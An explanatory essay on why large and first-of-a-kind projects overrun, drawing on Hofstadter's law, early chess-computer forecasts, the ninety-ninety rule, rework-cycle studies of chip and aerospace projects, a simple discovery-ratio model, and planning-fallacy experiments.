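# Hidden Subproblems and Why Hard Efforts Take Longer Than Expected

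## Hofstadter's law, the ninety-ninety rule and the question they raise

Large projects often finish late and over budget. Sometimes this is because prices rise or a supplier fails, but often it is because finishing one part of the work reveals further parts that nobody had planned for. A builder lifts a floor and finds rot. A programmer gets a feature working and then learns that it fails whenever two people use it at once. People who study and run such projects disagree about why this happens. Some think the extra work can't be seen until someone starts. Others think the planners could have seen it, but either failed to look or kept quiet because a low estimate wins approval. The disagreement matters to anyone attempting something new, including researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Those researchers have not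 agreed on what a finished solution would look like.

The best-known statement of the general experience is a joke by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), about self-reference in mathematics, art and music, includes Hofstadter's Law: "It always takes longer than you expect, even when you take into account ..." Read loosely, the law means that people correct for past lateness but correct too little. Read literally, it applies again to each padded estimate, so no finite allowance is ever enough. The literal reading is false, since projects do end.

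### The chess forecasts

Hofstadter's evidence was computer chess. He wrote that in the early days people expected a computer to become world champion within ten years, but after ten years that still seemed more than ten years away.

The most famous forecast of this kind came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, in a lecture that Simon delivered in 1957. Conversable Economist's blog post *1957* (2020) quotes it at length. Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and made three more ten-year forecasts about mathematical theorems, music and psychology. The evidence was thin. One program played decent checkers, and several others could play basic chess. Simon warned the audience that there were still very few successful examples.

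No computer had become world chess champion by 1967, when the ten-year forecast ran out, or by 1979, when Hofstadter wrote. In 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in a match. In May 1997, forty years after the forecast, an improved Deep Blue beat him by 3.5 games to 2.5. Even then the forecast was not strictly fulfilled, because, as Chabris pointed out in *Brave New Chess World*, the match was not for the title and Kasparov remained champion.

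Deep Blue won by looking ahead very fast. It generated its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on for many turns. It scored the position at the end of each line with a formula that weighed features such as material and the safety of the king. Then it worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose what was best for itself, to find the move with the best guaranteed result. A shortcut known as alpha-beta pruning let it skip lines that could not affect the choice. Searching deeper in chess takes much more computation, because a typical position allows about 35 legal moves and each further turn multiplies the possibilities. The Deep Blue team used powerful hardware to do this. Their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, describe a supercomputer of 30 linked nodes with 16 special chess chips on each, which together examined 200 million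 positions a second on average.

Late in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, as moody as a person, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, called that guess "thoroughly disproved by the event", since Deep Blue could not even have answered the question "What is checkmate?" Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Deep Blue's win in 1997 took away that example, but Davis had allowed for such a result and held that the power to abstract would still matter far beyond chess. Hofstadter had already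 conceded the narrower point in February 1996, when he told a reporter, in a story that ran in The Spokesman-Review, "I used to think chess required thought," and said he now realised that it did not.

Simon and Newell underestimated the work that computer chess required. Hofstadter, who had made their kind of mistake famous, made the opposite one by listing an obstacle that the engineers found a way around. Simon's lecture helps to explain why they could. He called a problem ill-structured if its essential variables are words or symbols rather than numbers, if its goal is vague, or if nobody has a practical procedure for solving it. Chess has exact rules and a clear goal. In 1957 it mainly lacked a practical procedure, which faster machines could supply.

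The detour had obstacles of its own, of course. According to the Hot Chips slides, the designers wrote scoring terms to counter every known weakness of chess computers, and then added "hooks to handle new weaknesses, if they appear", using extra hardware outside the main chip. This is planning for a problem that one cannot yet name. (The builders reported in 2002 that they never used the extra hardware.)

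By the 1990s some experts had overcorrected for the missed forecasts and become too pessimistic. After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. They needed about fifteen months, and in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) acknowledged that the second match had proved him and many others wrong. "Always" in Hofstadter's law is therefore an exaggeration, even in the field that Hofstadter took it from.

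Simon never regarded the forecast as a failure. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that, in the same position, he would make them again for the same reasons. He did not spell out the defence there, but one version of it appears in Simon and Seirawan (1997), *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, where the chess grandmaster Yasser Seirawan wrote that the human's defeat was inevitable, whether it came in 1997 or in 2007. That is a reasonable way to judge a claim about what machines can do, but the forecast also set a schedule, which was wrong by a factor of four.

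### The ninety-ninety rule and Hartree's maxim

Programmers have their own versions of the joke. In 1985 Jon Bentley asked readers of his programming column in *Communications of the ACM* for advice short enough to fit on a bumper sticker. He printed the results that September in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* (1985). Tom Cargill of Bell Labs contributed the rule that the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the development time, and the remaining 10 percent takes "the other 90 percent". Bentley called it the "Rule of Credibility", but the name that lasted is the one in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, which lists it as the *Ninety-Ninety Rule*.

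Suppose a plan allows 100 days. On day 90 the programmer has written 90 percent of the code and sincerely reports that ten days remain. If Cargill is right, 90 days remain and the project ends on day 180. Progress on the last tenth of the code is nine times slower than before, and nothing in the first 90 days gave any sign of this.

The Jargon File entry also includes an older maxim, which its editors attribute, without a citation, to Douglas Hartree, a British computing pioneer who died in 1958: "The time from now until the completion of the project tends to become constant." This is gloomier than Cargill's rule, under which a project runs 80 percent over and then finishes. A project that strictly obeyed Hartree's maxim would have ten days to go today and still have ten days to go next year. Similarly, the computer scientist Bill Wulf told Bentley that a large system has ten known minor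 bugs today and will have ten different ones next month.

These sayings are jokes and observations, and nobody derived the figures in the ninety-ninety rule from data. Bentley told readers to take all the sayings with a grain of salt and pointed out that some contradict one another. Al Schapira of Bell Labs, for example, supplied one rule to always do the hard part first, because it may prove impossible, and another to always do the easy part first, because what looks easy often turns out to be hard. Bentley also explained that the name beside a rule usually belongs to whoever sent it to him, who may not be the person who coined it. The sayings are also subject to selection bias, since a project that finishes on time gives nobody a reason to coin one.

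Some studies have measured the habit behind the jokes. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* in the mid-1970s that disastrous delay usually comes from "termites, not tornadoes", meaning many small slips rather than one calamity. He cited studies of project schedules in which estimates that were too low barely changed until about three weeks before the planned finish. *The Use of Subjective Probability Estimates in Assessing Project Completion Times*, a short communication in the journal *Management Science*, likewise found little evidence that estimates become more accurate in the period before work starts. Planners in its data revised their estimates before starting more often than those in an earlier study of new construction, perhaps because maintenance is harder to specify in advance.

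### One renovation, and the terms it illustrates

A couple buy a hundred-year-old house and hire a builder to put in a new kitchen. The builder estimates ten weeks, but the job takes sixteen. The extra six weeks are the *overrun*, the amount by which actual time or cost exceeds the estimate.

The floor took three of those weeks. The builder took up the old boards and found that the joists underneath were rotten. A kitchen needs a sound floor, so replacing the joists was part of the job from the first day. It is a *hidden subproblem*, a piece of work that the goal requires but that was missing from the plan and was discovered only after work began.

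Two more weeks went on underfloor heating, which the couple asked for when they saw the floor open. This was a *scope change*, a deliberate change to the goal during the work, rather than a discovery of hidden work. The remaining week went on the tiling, which was always in the plan but took longer than the tiler had expected. Counting the whole overrun as hidden work would therefore give six weeks instead of the correct three. The same caution applies to the overrun of a power station.

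Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose an inspector sees the open wall and orders new wiring. If the regulations already required it for any new kitchen, the wiring is a hidden subproblem. If the couple then decide to rewire the bedrooms while the electrician is there, they have expanded the goal. The test is whether the original goal required the work, so it is hard to apply when the goal is vague. If the couple had set out to make the house "nicer", nobody could say whether the bedrooms were part of the job.

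A *first-of-a-kind effort* is one whose central method or product nobody has ever completed at the intended scale. The kitchen project, despite its surprises, is not one, because builders have been finding rotten joists for centuries. It would become one if the couple insisted on heating the house with a type of furnace that had so far run only on a laboratory bench. The 1957 chess forecast concerned a first-of-a-kind effort, as do most of the cases in which people argue seriously about hidden work.

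### Three explanations and two further questions

The builder's plan may have left out the joists because nobody could have seen them. The floor covered them and felt solid, and the only way to learn their condition was to start the job. If so, the builder made no error, and a more diligent builder would have written the same estimate.

Or perhaps the builder overlooked them. The kitchen smelled of damp, and half the houses in the street had needed new joists when their owners renovated. The builder could have learned about the joists by asking the neighbours, but estimated the job by imagining it going smoothly and adding up the steps.

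It is also possible that the builder suspected rot but deliberately left the joists out of his quotation. He would have known that an honest price would lose the work to a rival, and expected that the couple would have to pay once their floor was torn up.

The couple's bill is the same in every case, so the overrun alone cannot show what caused it. Similarly, a planner's estimate in the scheduling studies may stay flat because the bad news is not yet available, because he does not look for it, or because he would rather not pass it on. Each cause has a different remedy. If the rot was undetectable, it makes sense to lift a few boards early and keep some money in reserve. If the builder overlooked it, he should have consulted the record of similar houses. If he already knew, more information would help little, and the couple need a contract that makes him bear the cost of a low quotation.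 Real cases can combine these explanations, as when a builder half suspects the rot and avoids checking.

Whichever explanation is right, a further question is whether planners can forecast the amount of hidden work without knowing what it will be. A builder who doesn't know which joists are rotten may still know that kitchens in houses of this age usually run three weeks over, and so quote thirteen weeks instead of ten. The builder can do this because many similar kitchens have already been completed. It is less clear that the method works for a first-of-a-kind effort, which has no completed examples of the same kind to consult.

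The other question is whether new obstacles eventually stop appearing. A house has a limited number of joists, and once the builder has replaced the bad ones, the floor is done. Hartree's maxim describes a project in which new work appears as fast as the team finishes the old. Whether a project is more like the floor or Hartree's case depends on its discovery ratio, the average number of new tasks found for each task completed. Driverless cars are a useful case to study because they kept encountering unfamiliar situations long after their first successful demonstrations.

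## The view that obstacles can only be found by doing the work

The builder who left the rotten joists out of his kitchen estimate may have done nothing wrong. According to one view of overruns, plans for new work normally have gaps like his, which careful planning can't fill because the missing information comes only from doing the work. People who hold this view can accept that some planners are careless or dishonest, but they think a careful, honest planner would also have underestimated the job.

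The best argument for the view is that several concrete mechanisms stop a planner from seeing one task until somebody has done another. Some of these mechanisms rule out foresight more firmly than others.

### How work escapes the plan

Some tasks depend on how an earlier part turns out, so nobody can list them until that part exists. John Salvatier, who spent much of his teens working on his family's buildings, gives the example of basement stairs in his essay *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (2017). The stairs look simple, with two long boards, some treads, and a bracket at each end of every tread. But the boards turn out to be warped, because sawmills cut timber wet and it bends as it dries, so the builder buys straighter ones and redraws his lines. The screws then go in slightly crooked and pull the brackets off the lines. Drilling guide holes first would have prevented this,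 but a new screw tends to follow the old hole, so he has to move the brackets an inch or so.

Nobody could have planned to move the brackets an inch, because that task arose only from how the first screws went in. But an experienced carpenter would have drilled guide holes and lost no time. The stairs therefore show only that a beginner cannot foresee some obstacles, while the view claims that nobody can. This objection is weaker for first-of-a-kind efforts, where everybody is a beginner.

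Winston Royce, who worked on software for spacecraft missions, described a similar problem among experts in *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970). The paper examines a process that runs in fixed stages from requirements through design and coding to testing. Software engineers later named this sequence the waterfall, and they often cite Royce as its source, although he warned that it "invites failure". He worried about the test stage because a program's speed and memory use are first "experienced as distinguished from analyzed" there. If the program turns out too slow or too big, a local patch will not fix it. The team has to change the design or the requirements, which in effect sends it back to the start, and Royce put the possible overrun at up to 100 percent.

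He contrasted this with mistakes in the mathematics. Whole departments worked on the intellectually hard problems of orbital mechanics, but their results ended up as a few lines of arithmetic, and correcting an error there took a minor change to the code. The duller problem of fitting everything into the machine could double the cost.

Other faults arise from how parts combine. Several routines may each use a reasonable amount of memory and together need more than the computer has. In *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (2003), David Ford, an engineer, and John Sterman, who directed a simulation research group at MIT, give the example of a short circuit between two layers of a computer chip. Engineers find the fault when they test a prototype. They then have to trace it to the design, and the designers have to correct and recheck their work before anyone can lay out, build and test a new chip.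 The opportunities for such faults also grow faster than the number of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could clash.

Joining the parts early would help, but they are rarely all ready at once. A development engineer at a large manufacturer told Ford and Sterman, "Sometimes we have no choice, we just have to put something in." A prototype with a stand-in component can pass every test without showing its builders how the real component will behave.

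A fault can also stop a test before it reaches the next fault. If a program crashes when it starts, nobody learns that it also adds up invoices wrongly. Royce noticed that simple errors, which are the majority, "obscure the big mistakes", and he wanted a second person to read all the code and remove the simple errors before the main testing began.

Masking of this kind delays a project even when it adds no repairs. Suppose a design has five faults, and each round of testing and repair takes four weeks. If the first test exposes all five, the team needs four weeks. If each fault hides the next, the team makes the same five repairs but needs twenty weeks. After the fourth round, it cannot tell whether it will need a fifth.

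Finally, a fault may appear only at full size or after running for a long time. A famous example is the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, which made the plutonium for the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The reactor had a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 aluminium tubes running through it to hold the uranium (Department of Energy, 2020). DuPont based the design on results from Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago and a pilot plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The B Reactor's design power was 250 million watts, more than a million times that of the Chicago reactor (Voices of the Manhattan Project, *B Reactor*).

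The B Reactor started up on 26 September 1944, and the next day the reaction stopped. Fermi's group worked through the night and traced the failure to xenon, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the running reactor produced a form of xenon that captured the neutrons needed to sustain the reaction faster than the reactor could supply them. After the reaction stopped, the xenon decayed and the reactor could start again. A low-power reactor makes too little of this xenon to matter, and even a powerful one takes hours to accumulate it, so neither a small test nor a short one would have exposed the problem. Impurities that build up as a chemical plant runs cause similar trouble.

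This obstacle was partly foreseeable. The physicist John Wheeler had warned that xenon and similar elements might poison the reaction, though it took a working reactor to show how severe the problem was. The project recovered because George Graves, an engineer at DuPont, had insisted on room for extra fuel, despite complaints from some scientists that the company was being too cautious. The operators loaded about 500 more tubes, and the reactor was running smoothly by November, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*. To insist on this margin, Graves needed only to suspect that the physicists had missed something. Deep Blue's designers also included spare hardware but never used it, so such a margin is not always needed.

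### Why a second attempt goes better

If these mechanisms are real, a team that builds the same kind of thing again should meet far fewer surprises. The parts already exist, the team has joined them once and removed the faults that hid other faults, and a full-size version has run long enough to reveal faults that develop slowly. For example, when Hanford's next reactors started up, their operators already knew about xenon.

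Salvatier adds that people stop noticing the details of a task once they become familiar. Someone who grows vegetables or uses a new programming tool for the first time runs into one problem after another. With practice the problems go away, and the person concludes that the task was simple all along. Familiarity makes people quick at the task but poor judges of how much a newcomer will have to discover, and perhaps of how much they will have to discover themselves when they next try something unfamiliar.

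People also notice different details in the same job. Salvatier, his brother and their father once had to work out where to cut the long boards for a garage staircase. Salvatier had noticed that the geometry was tricky, so he wanted to fetch his trigonometry textbook and calculate the angle. His father had noticed that a calculation ignores the shape of the actual plank, so he wanted to hold the board in place and trace the line. Neither could see what the other had noticed, and they stayed annoyed with each other for three hours.

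Salvatier concludes from cases like these that the harder the mission, the more details determine whether it succeeds. Venkatesh Rao objects in *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, using an intricate animation generated by code short enough to fit in a tweet. What looks like endless detail may contain very little information. If that held for projects, someone who knew the underlying rules could work out the obstacles in advance. Sometimes this is possible. An engineer can calculate on paper, for example, that Salvatier's reusable rocket becomes so light as its fuel burns that it cannot hover unless its engine can throttle down very far. But a rule helps only a planner who already knows it. Even then, a carpenter who knows that timber warps as it dries can expect bent boards but can't predict from that alone which way a particular board will bend.

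Royce advised deliberately building a wholly new program twice and delivering the second version to the customer. For a 30-month project, he suggested spending about ten months on a small pilot version, run with fairly formal controls. A 12-month project might allow only three months for the pilot, so its builders would need the judgement to go straight to the trouble spots and ignore whatever is routine. The pilot replaces guesses about speed and memory with measurements. Royce thought this worth the money because, in his experience, human judgement on such questions is "invariably and seriously optimistic". Pilots can still miss problems, and the Oak Ridge pilot plant did not reveal the xenon problem at Hanford.

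### The rework cycle

Hidden work often consists of redoing something that everybody believed was finished. Such rework counts as a hidden subproblem because the goal requires it and the plan left it out. The management consultant Kenneth Cooper spent years studying rework, and by 1993 he and his colleagues had analysed more than sixty large projects in fields such as aerospace, shipbuilding and software. *The rework cycle* (Cooper, 1993), a series of three articles for project managers, describes the model behind his computer simulations as pools of work joined by pipes. Modellers call the amount of work in a pool at a given moment a stock, and the rate at which work moves through a pipe a flow.

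Every task starts in the pool of work to be done. People complete tasks at a rate that depends on how many people there are and how productive they are. Cooper uses "quality" for the fraction of tasks they do correctly. If quality is 0.7, 70 of every 100 tasks move to the pool of work really done and never need attention again. The other 30 move to the pool of *undiscovered rework*, which is work counted as finished that contains faults no one has found yet. When a test, or a colleague who relies on the work, exposes a fault, the task moves to the pool of known rework and someone has to do it again. The same quality applies to repairs, so some of them also fail and have to be redone.

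This structure explains how a manager can report progress honestly and still be badly wrong. Suppose a team has to produce 100 drawings and turns out ten a week at a quality of 0.7. After nine weeks it has finished 90 drawings, and the manager reports that the job is 90 percent complete. But 27 of the 90 contain faults that nobody has spotted, so only 63 are right. The manager has counted the undiscovered rework as finished work, because a faulty drawing looks like a sound one until someone finds the fault.

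In the opening article of the series, Cooper (1993) blamed the standard planning tools for reinforcing the mistake. These tools class each task as to do, in process or done, with no category for a task that is done but wrong. He argued that rework can make up most of the effort and cost of a complex project.

In the closing article, Cooper (1993) estimated that under typical conditions a conscientious manager might report 90 percent when only 75 or 80 percent is really done. One client's development project, with 1,000 staff, had seemed to be between two-thirds and three-quarters complete. A year later it seemed no further along, and the client called this the "Lost Year". Cooper concluded that under conditions like these a project can report 70 percent when the true figure is 30. The team had made 25 to 30 percentage points of real progress that year, but it had also found faults in work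 it had already counted, so the reported figure did not change.

The damage depends heavily on how long faults stay hidden. Cooper found that faults in design work typically went undiscovered for between a quarter and three-quarters of the scheduled length of the original design effort. Meanwhile, other people build on the faulty work, and their results must be redone too. One of his clients had encouraged its teams to reach a high level of "completion" before they tested a prototype of the whole system. When it began testing much earlier, it spent more on testing, but the total time and cost fell significantly. Cooper noted that the managers found the early bad news a little frightening at first.

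### The 90% syndrome and the Rattlesnake chip

Project managers call the resulting pattern the *90% syndrome*. As Ford and Sterman define it, a project reaches about 90 percent completion on schedule, stalls, and finishes after roughly twice the planned time. This is almost exactly Tom Cargill's ninety-ninety rule, but it describes what researchers observed in the field. The complaint predates Cargill's rule. In 1970, Royce urged managers to demand written documents so that a designer could not claim to be 90 percent finished month after month.

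Ford and Sterman's clearest case is Rattlesnake, their name for a chip project at a leading semiconductor firm. The plan allowed 34 weeks for a single pass from product definition through design, layout and a prototype to production. The work seemed to go smoothly, if a little slowly, and at week 34 the project appeared to be 79 percent complete. Then tests on the prototype revealed major problems, and the team had to revise the design. Tests on the second prototype found more problems, and the team had to revise the design again. The project finished in week 81.

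Some of the later problems may have been present from the beginning, masked by the earlier ones, or the first redesign may have introduced them. Either way, the 79 percent measured *reported* progress, as Ford and Sterman (2003) make clear in a companion paper, *The Liar's Club*. It included design work that the team would have to redo. Reported progress averaged about 2.3 percent a week up to the deadline and less than half a percent a week afterwards.

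A second chip, which the researchers called Python, did somewhat better. Its team planned 39 weeks, had apparently completed 73 percent of the work by then, and finished in week 69. The researchers picked these two projects to illustrate a syndrome, so they can't show how common it is. However, a senior manager at one company told them that its products took an average of 225 percent of the projected time, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 85 percent.

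Ford and Sterman then built a simulation in which work passes between phases such as design and testing, and in which faults may travel some distance before anyone catches them. With plausible settings it closely reproduced Python's stall, even though the simulated project had all the staff it needed. So the syndrome does not require laziness or a shortage of people. It can result simply from the order in which the work has to happen, in which case hiring more engineers does little to cure it. (Some teams also hide rework that they know about, which makes the stall worse, but that belongs to the rival explanation.)

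### A simple model of discovery

A simple arithmetic model illustrates how such overruns can arise. Its only parameter is the discovery ratio, *m*, which is the number of new tasks found per task completed. A faulty task that needs redoing counts as a new one.

Suppose a plan contains one unit of work. Doing it reveals *m* units more. Doing those reveals *m* times *m*, or *m*², and so on. The expected total is

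1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*), provided that *m* is less than 1.

To see why, call the total *S*. The planned unit contributes 1 and reveals *m* further units, each of which starts its own chain with an expected total of *S*. So *S* = 1 + *mS*, which rearranges to *S* = 1/(1 − *m*).

Let *m* be 0.5, so that each completed week of work reveals half a week more. A ten-week plan then takes 20 weeks. Suppose a planner tries to allow for hidden work. She reasons that ten weeks of tasks will reveal five weeks of extra ones, so she quotes 15 weeks. That is five weeks short, because the extra tasks reveal more tasks of their own. If she allows for those too, she quotes 17.5 weeks and is 2.5 weeks short. Each further allowance halves the remaining gap but never closes it.

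This is one exact reading of Hofstadter's Law. The law stops applying to someone who knows *m*, because they can add up the whole series and quote 20 weeks, which is enough on average.

| Discovery ratio *m* | Expected length of a 10-week plan | Estimate allowing for one round of discovery | Estimate allowing for two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 weeks | 12 weeks | 12.4 weeks |
| 0.5 | 20 weeks | 15 weeks | 17.5 weeks |
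| 0.8 | 50 weeks | 18 weeks | 24.4 weeks |
| 0.9 | 100 weeks | 19 weeks | 27.1 weeks |

An allowance for one round is nearly right when *m* is low but hardly helps when *m* is high, where small errors in *m* also change the total greatly. A planner who believes that *m* is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 will expect five times the planned work and get ten. Mistaking 0.3 for 0.2 changes the total only from 1.25 to 1.43 times the plan. Such errors are easy to make with real data. Cooper suggested estimating quality by counting revisions, and gave the example of 350 second revisions to 500 drawings that had already had a first. That makes *m* 0.7 and the total work 3.3 times the plan. A count of 400 would have made the total five times the plan.

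When *m* = 1, the team finds one new task for each one it finishes, as in Hartree's maxim, and the sum has no finite value. When *m* is above 1, the list of tasks grows as people work.

Luck also matters more when *m* is high. Suppose the number of tasks revealed by each completed task follows a Poisson distribution, a standard description of independent chance events. A project that starts with ten tasks will then average 20 in total if *m* is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about six. If *m* is 0.9, it will average 100, with a standard deviation of about 95, nearly as large as the average.

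Rattlesnake took 81 weeks against 34 planned, or 2.4 times as long, which implies an *m* of about 0.58. Python's figures imply about 0.43. Cooper's formula for rework matches the one above if *m* is one minus quality, so his ranges for different industries convert directly to values of *m*.

| Type of project | Full cycles of rework reported by Cooper | Implied *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | From very little to about 1.5 | Up to 0.6 |
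| Design of large construction projects | About 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| Electronic systems | 1 to 9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Advanced military aerospace | Typically at least 4 | 0.8 or more |

The view would predict this ordering. Many of the commercial software projects adapted earlier products, whereas the aerospace ones usually involved substantial research, and Cooper thought it clear that a larger technological leap means more rounds of rework. But the evidence is only suggestive, because military projects also differ from commercial ones in their customers and contracts. Cooper also acknowledged that troubled projects were overrepresented in his sample, since companies rarely call in consultants for a project that is going well.

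### What the model leaves out

Some design tasks cause far more rework than others, and a single number *m* can't represent this difference. In *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, Robert Smith and Steven Eppinger (1995) replaced *m* with a matrix *A*, a table in which each entry is the amount of rework that one unit of work on one task creates for another. If *u*₀ lists the work in the original plan, the total work is (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*u*₀, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

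In an invented example, each unit of work on the design of a brake caliper creates 0.9 units of rework on the disc it grips, and each unit of work on the disc creates 0.4 units of rework on the caliper. The designers end up doing the disc work about 3.0 times and the caliper work about 2.2 times. Whether the work ends depends on the whole loop. A change that goes from caliper to disc and back returns at 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, of its original size, so the process settles. In general, a process settles if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these rework figures, which measures how much the work grows or shrinks per round, is below 1. Smith and Eppinger thought that a process that never settles would have either no feasible solution or designers who refuse to compromise.

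Their model, like the simple one, holds the ratios constant. They admitted that this was easier to defend mathematically than empirically, and cited evidence that each round of design tends to take less time than the one before. If *m* starts at 0.8 and halves with every round, a ten-week plan takes about 22 weeks, compared with 50 if *m* stays at 0.8. The ratio can also rise suddenly. Rattlesnake's team met its major problems when it tested whole prototypes, so an *m* measured during the quiet early months would have been far too low.

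Smith and Eppinger also assumed that the designers know all the tasks at the start and how they affect one another. They considered this reasonable for a company designing another brake system, which was their test case at General Motors, but less reasonable for a completely new technology. So their model works best for projects with the fewest hidden subproblems.

Tasks also differ in size. Cooper pointed out that a second revision of a drawing usually takes less effort than the original, and he adjusted his figures to compensate. Simply counting revisions will therefore overstate *m*, while counting a complete redesign as a single new task will understate it.

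The formula gives an amount of work, not calendar time. If a team discovers ten extra tasks and can give them to ten people at once, the delay may be short. If it has to wait for a new prototype after each repair, the delay may be long even when the repairs are small. Ford and Sterman's simulations include both effects. In their base case, the total work was 1.55 times the original scope. When they let the phases overlap 50 percent more, the project finished 22 percent sooner and the total work fell to 1.27 times the scope, an apparent drop in *m* from 0.35 to 0.21. Part of that drop was rework that the simulated team never discovered, and the share of the work that reached the customer with uncorrected errors rose from 5 to 6.7 percent. A low discovery ratio can therefore mean that a project has few faults or that the team isn't finding them.

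The 0.58 for Rattlesnake restates its overrun but does not explain it, because any late project will yield some value of *m*. The figure also includes planned tasks that simply went slowly, as the tiling did in the kitchen, so the share due to hidden work must be smaller. The model would be more credible if the *m* measured on one project accurately predicted the length of the next.

Ford and Sterman's findings also count against the strictest version of the view. They wrote that experienced managers expect designs to need repeating, but often have to plan with "stretch objectives" because their superiors believe tight targets keep people motivated. Python's developers repeatedly called the plans unrealistically optimistic, including the assumption of little or no rework. Plenty of people at the firm could have told the planners to expect faults, even though nobody could have named the specific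 ones before the first prototype existed.

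## The view that planners overlooked or concealed the obstacles

Python's schedule left out rework that experienced people at the firm expected. The planners may have honestly failed to use what was already known, or someone may have known about the obstacles and kept quiet because a low estimate or a progress report that showed no problems suited them better.

### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the *planning fallacy*, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take even after many earlier ones have run late. They attributed it to planners usually taking an internal approach, in which they think through the particular job and add up its parts. The external approach is to ask how long such projects usually last, as the kitchen builder could have done by looking at similar houses.

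The internal approach tends to give estimates that are too low, because a plan stays on schedule only if nothing disrupts it. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Suppose there are ten independent risks, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a delay. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the building will probably be late. A planner who considers the risks one at a time can reasonably dismiss each one. Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding a margin rarely helps enough, because people start from the original estimate and stay too close to it. They compared the error to a visual illusion, which still looks convincing to someone who knows it is false.

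The best-known tests of the idea are those of Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, along with dates for everything going as well and as poorly as it possibly could. On average, the students expected to take 34 days and took 56. Even their worst-case dates averaged 49 days, and only about half the students met them. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished when record-keeping ended two semesters later, so the true error was larger.

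The students' estimates roughly predicted the order in which they would finish, although the dates were wrong. Those who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did, with a correlation of 0.77.

To check whether the students had only wanted to sound capable, the researchers asked 104 other undergraduates to name a school task and a personal one, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. Telling some of them that their predictions would be compared with the results made no difference. The school tasks took 10.7 days against a predicted 5.8, and the personal ones 9.2 against 5.0. On average, the students had been at least 70 percent sure that they would finish on time, but they did so in only about 40 percent of cases.

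In another study, students predicted when they would finish a school project while thinking aloud into a tape recorder. On average, 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for getting the work done, while only 3 percent concerned problems that might arise and 1 percent concerned past problems. When asked, most could remember a late project, but they gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own lateness than for a friend's. An academic who blames last weekend's unfinished work on a visit from the in-laws will expect to finish this weekend, when they are away.

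Buehler and colleagues then tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. Some students only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then worked out the finishing date it implied and described how the tutorial might take that long.

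| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Recalled them and applied them to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

Students could admit that they usually finished a day before the deadline and still expect to do much better this time. Applying their past experience to the task removed the bias, because the students who were now too pessimistic balanced those who were still too optimistic. But the typical prediction remained off by about two days, early or late. Other students who predicted for someone in the first group were too pessimistic, guessing 8.5 days.

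Professionals make the same mistake. Buehler and colleagues cite a study in which engineers consistently underestimated the time needed to overhaul equipment in power stations.

### Asking people to list the steps

If planners forget steps that they could have thought of, asking them to list the steps should improve their estimates. Kruger and Evans tested this in their 2004 paper *If you don't want to be late, enumerate*. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes one experiment in which people predicted how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed the people they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates than those who gave a figure at once. Kruger and Evans called this unpacking the task, and thought it worked because people do not naturally break a job down in enough detail and the list reminds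 them of parts they would have neglected. *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory*, a paper on eyewitnesses' judgements of time, reports that unpacking also reduced bias in estimates for preparing food and getting ready for a date.

The effect depends on which steps come to mind. Hadjichristidis and his colleagues asked 152 students in Italy how long they would need to format the same dictionary entry to match a printed copy. The average estimate was 8.5 minutes when the question mentioned no particular step. It rose to 12.7 minutes when the question mentioned inserting special phonetic characters, which is fiddly, and fell to 6.2 when it mentioned italics and boldface.

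The same researchers asked other students how long they would take to get ready for a date after a run. Students reminded of the first step, taking off the jogging clothes, estimated 74 minutes on average (weighting men and women equally). Those reminded of the last step, putting on the chosen outfit, estimated 49, and those reminded of neither estimated 58. Naming steps that people would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower, made no reliable difference. Nobody carried out the tasks, so these studies show how estimates change, not whether they become more accurate.

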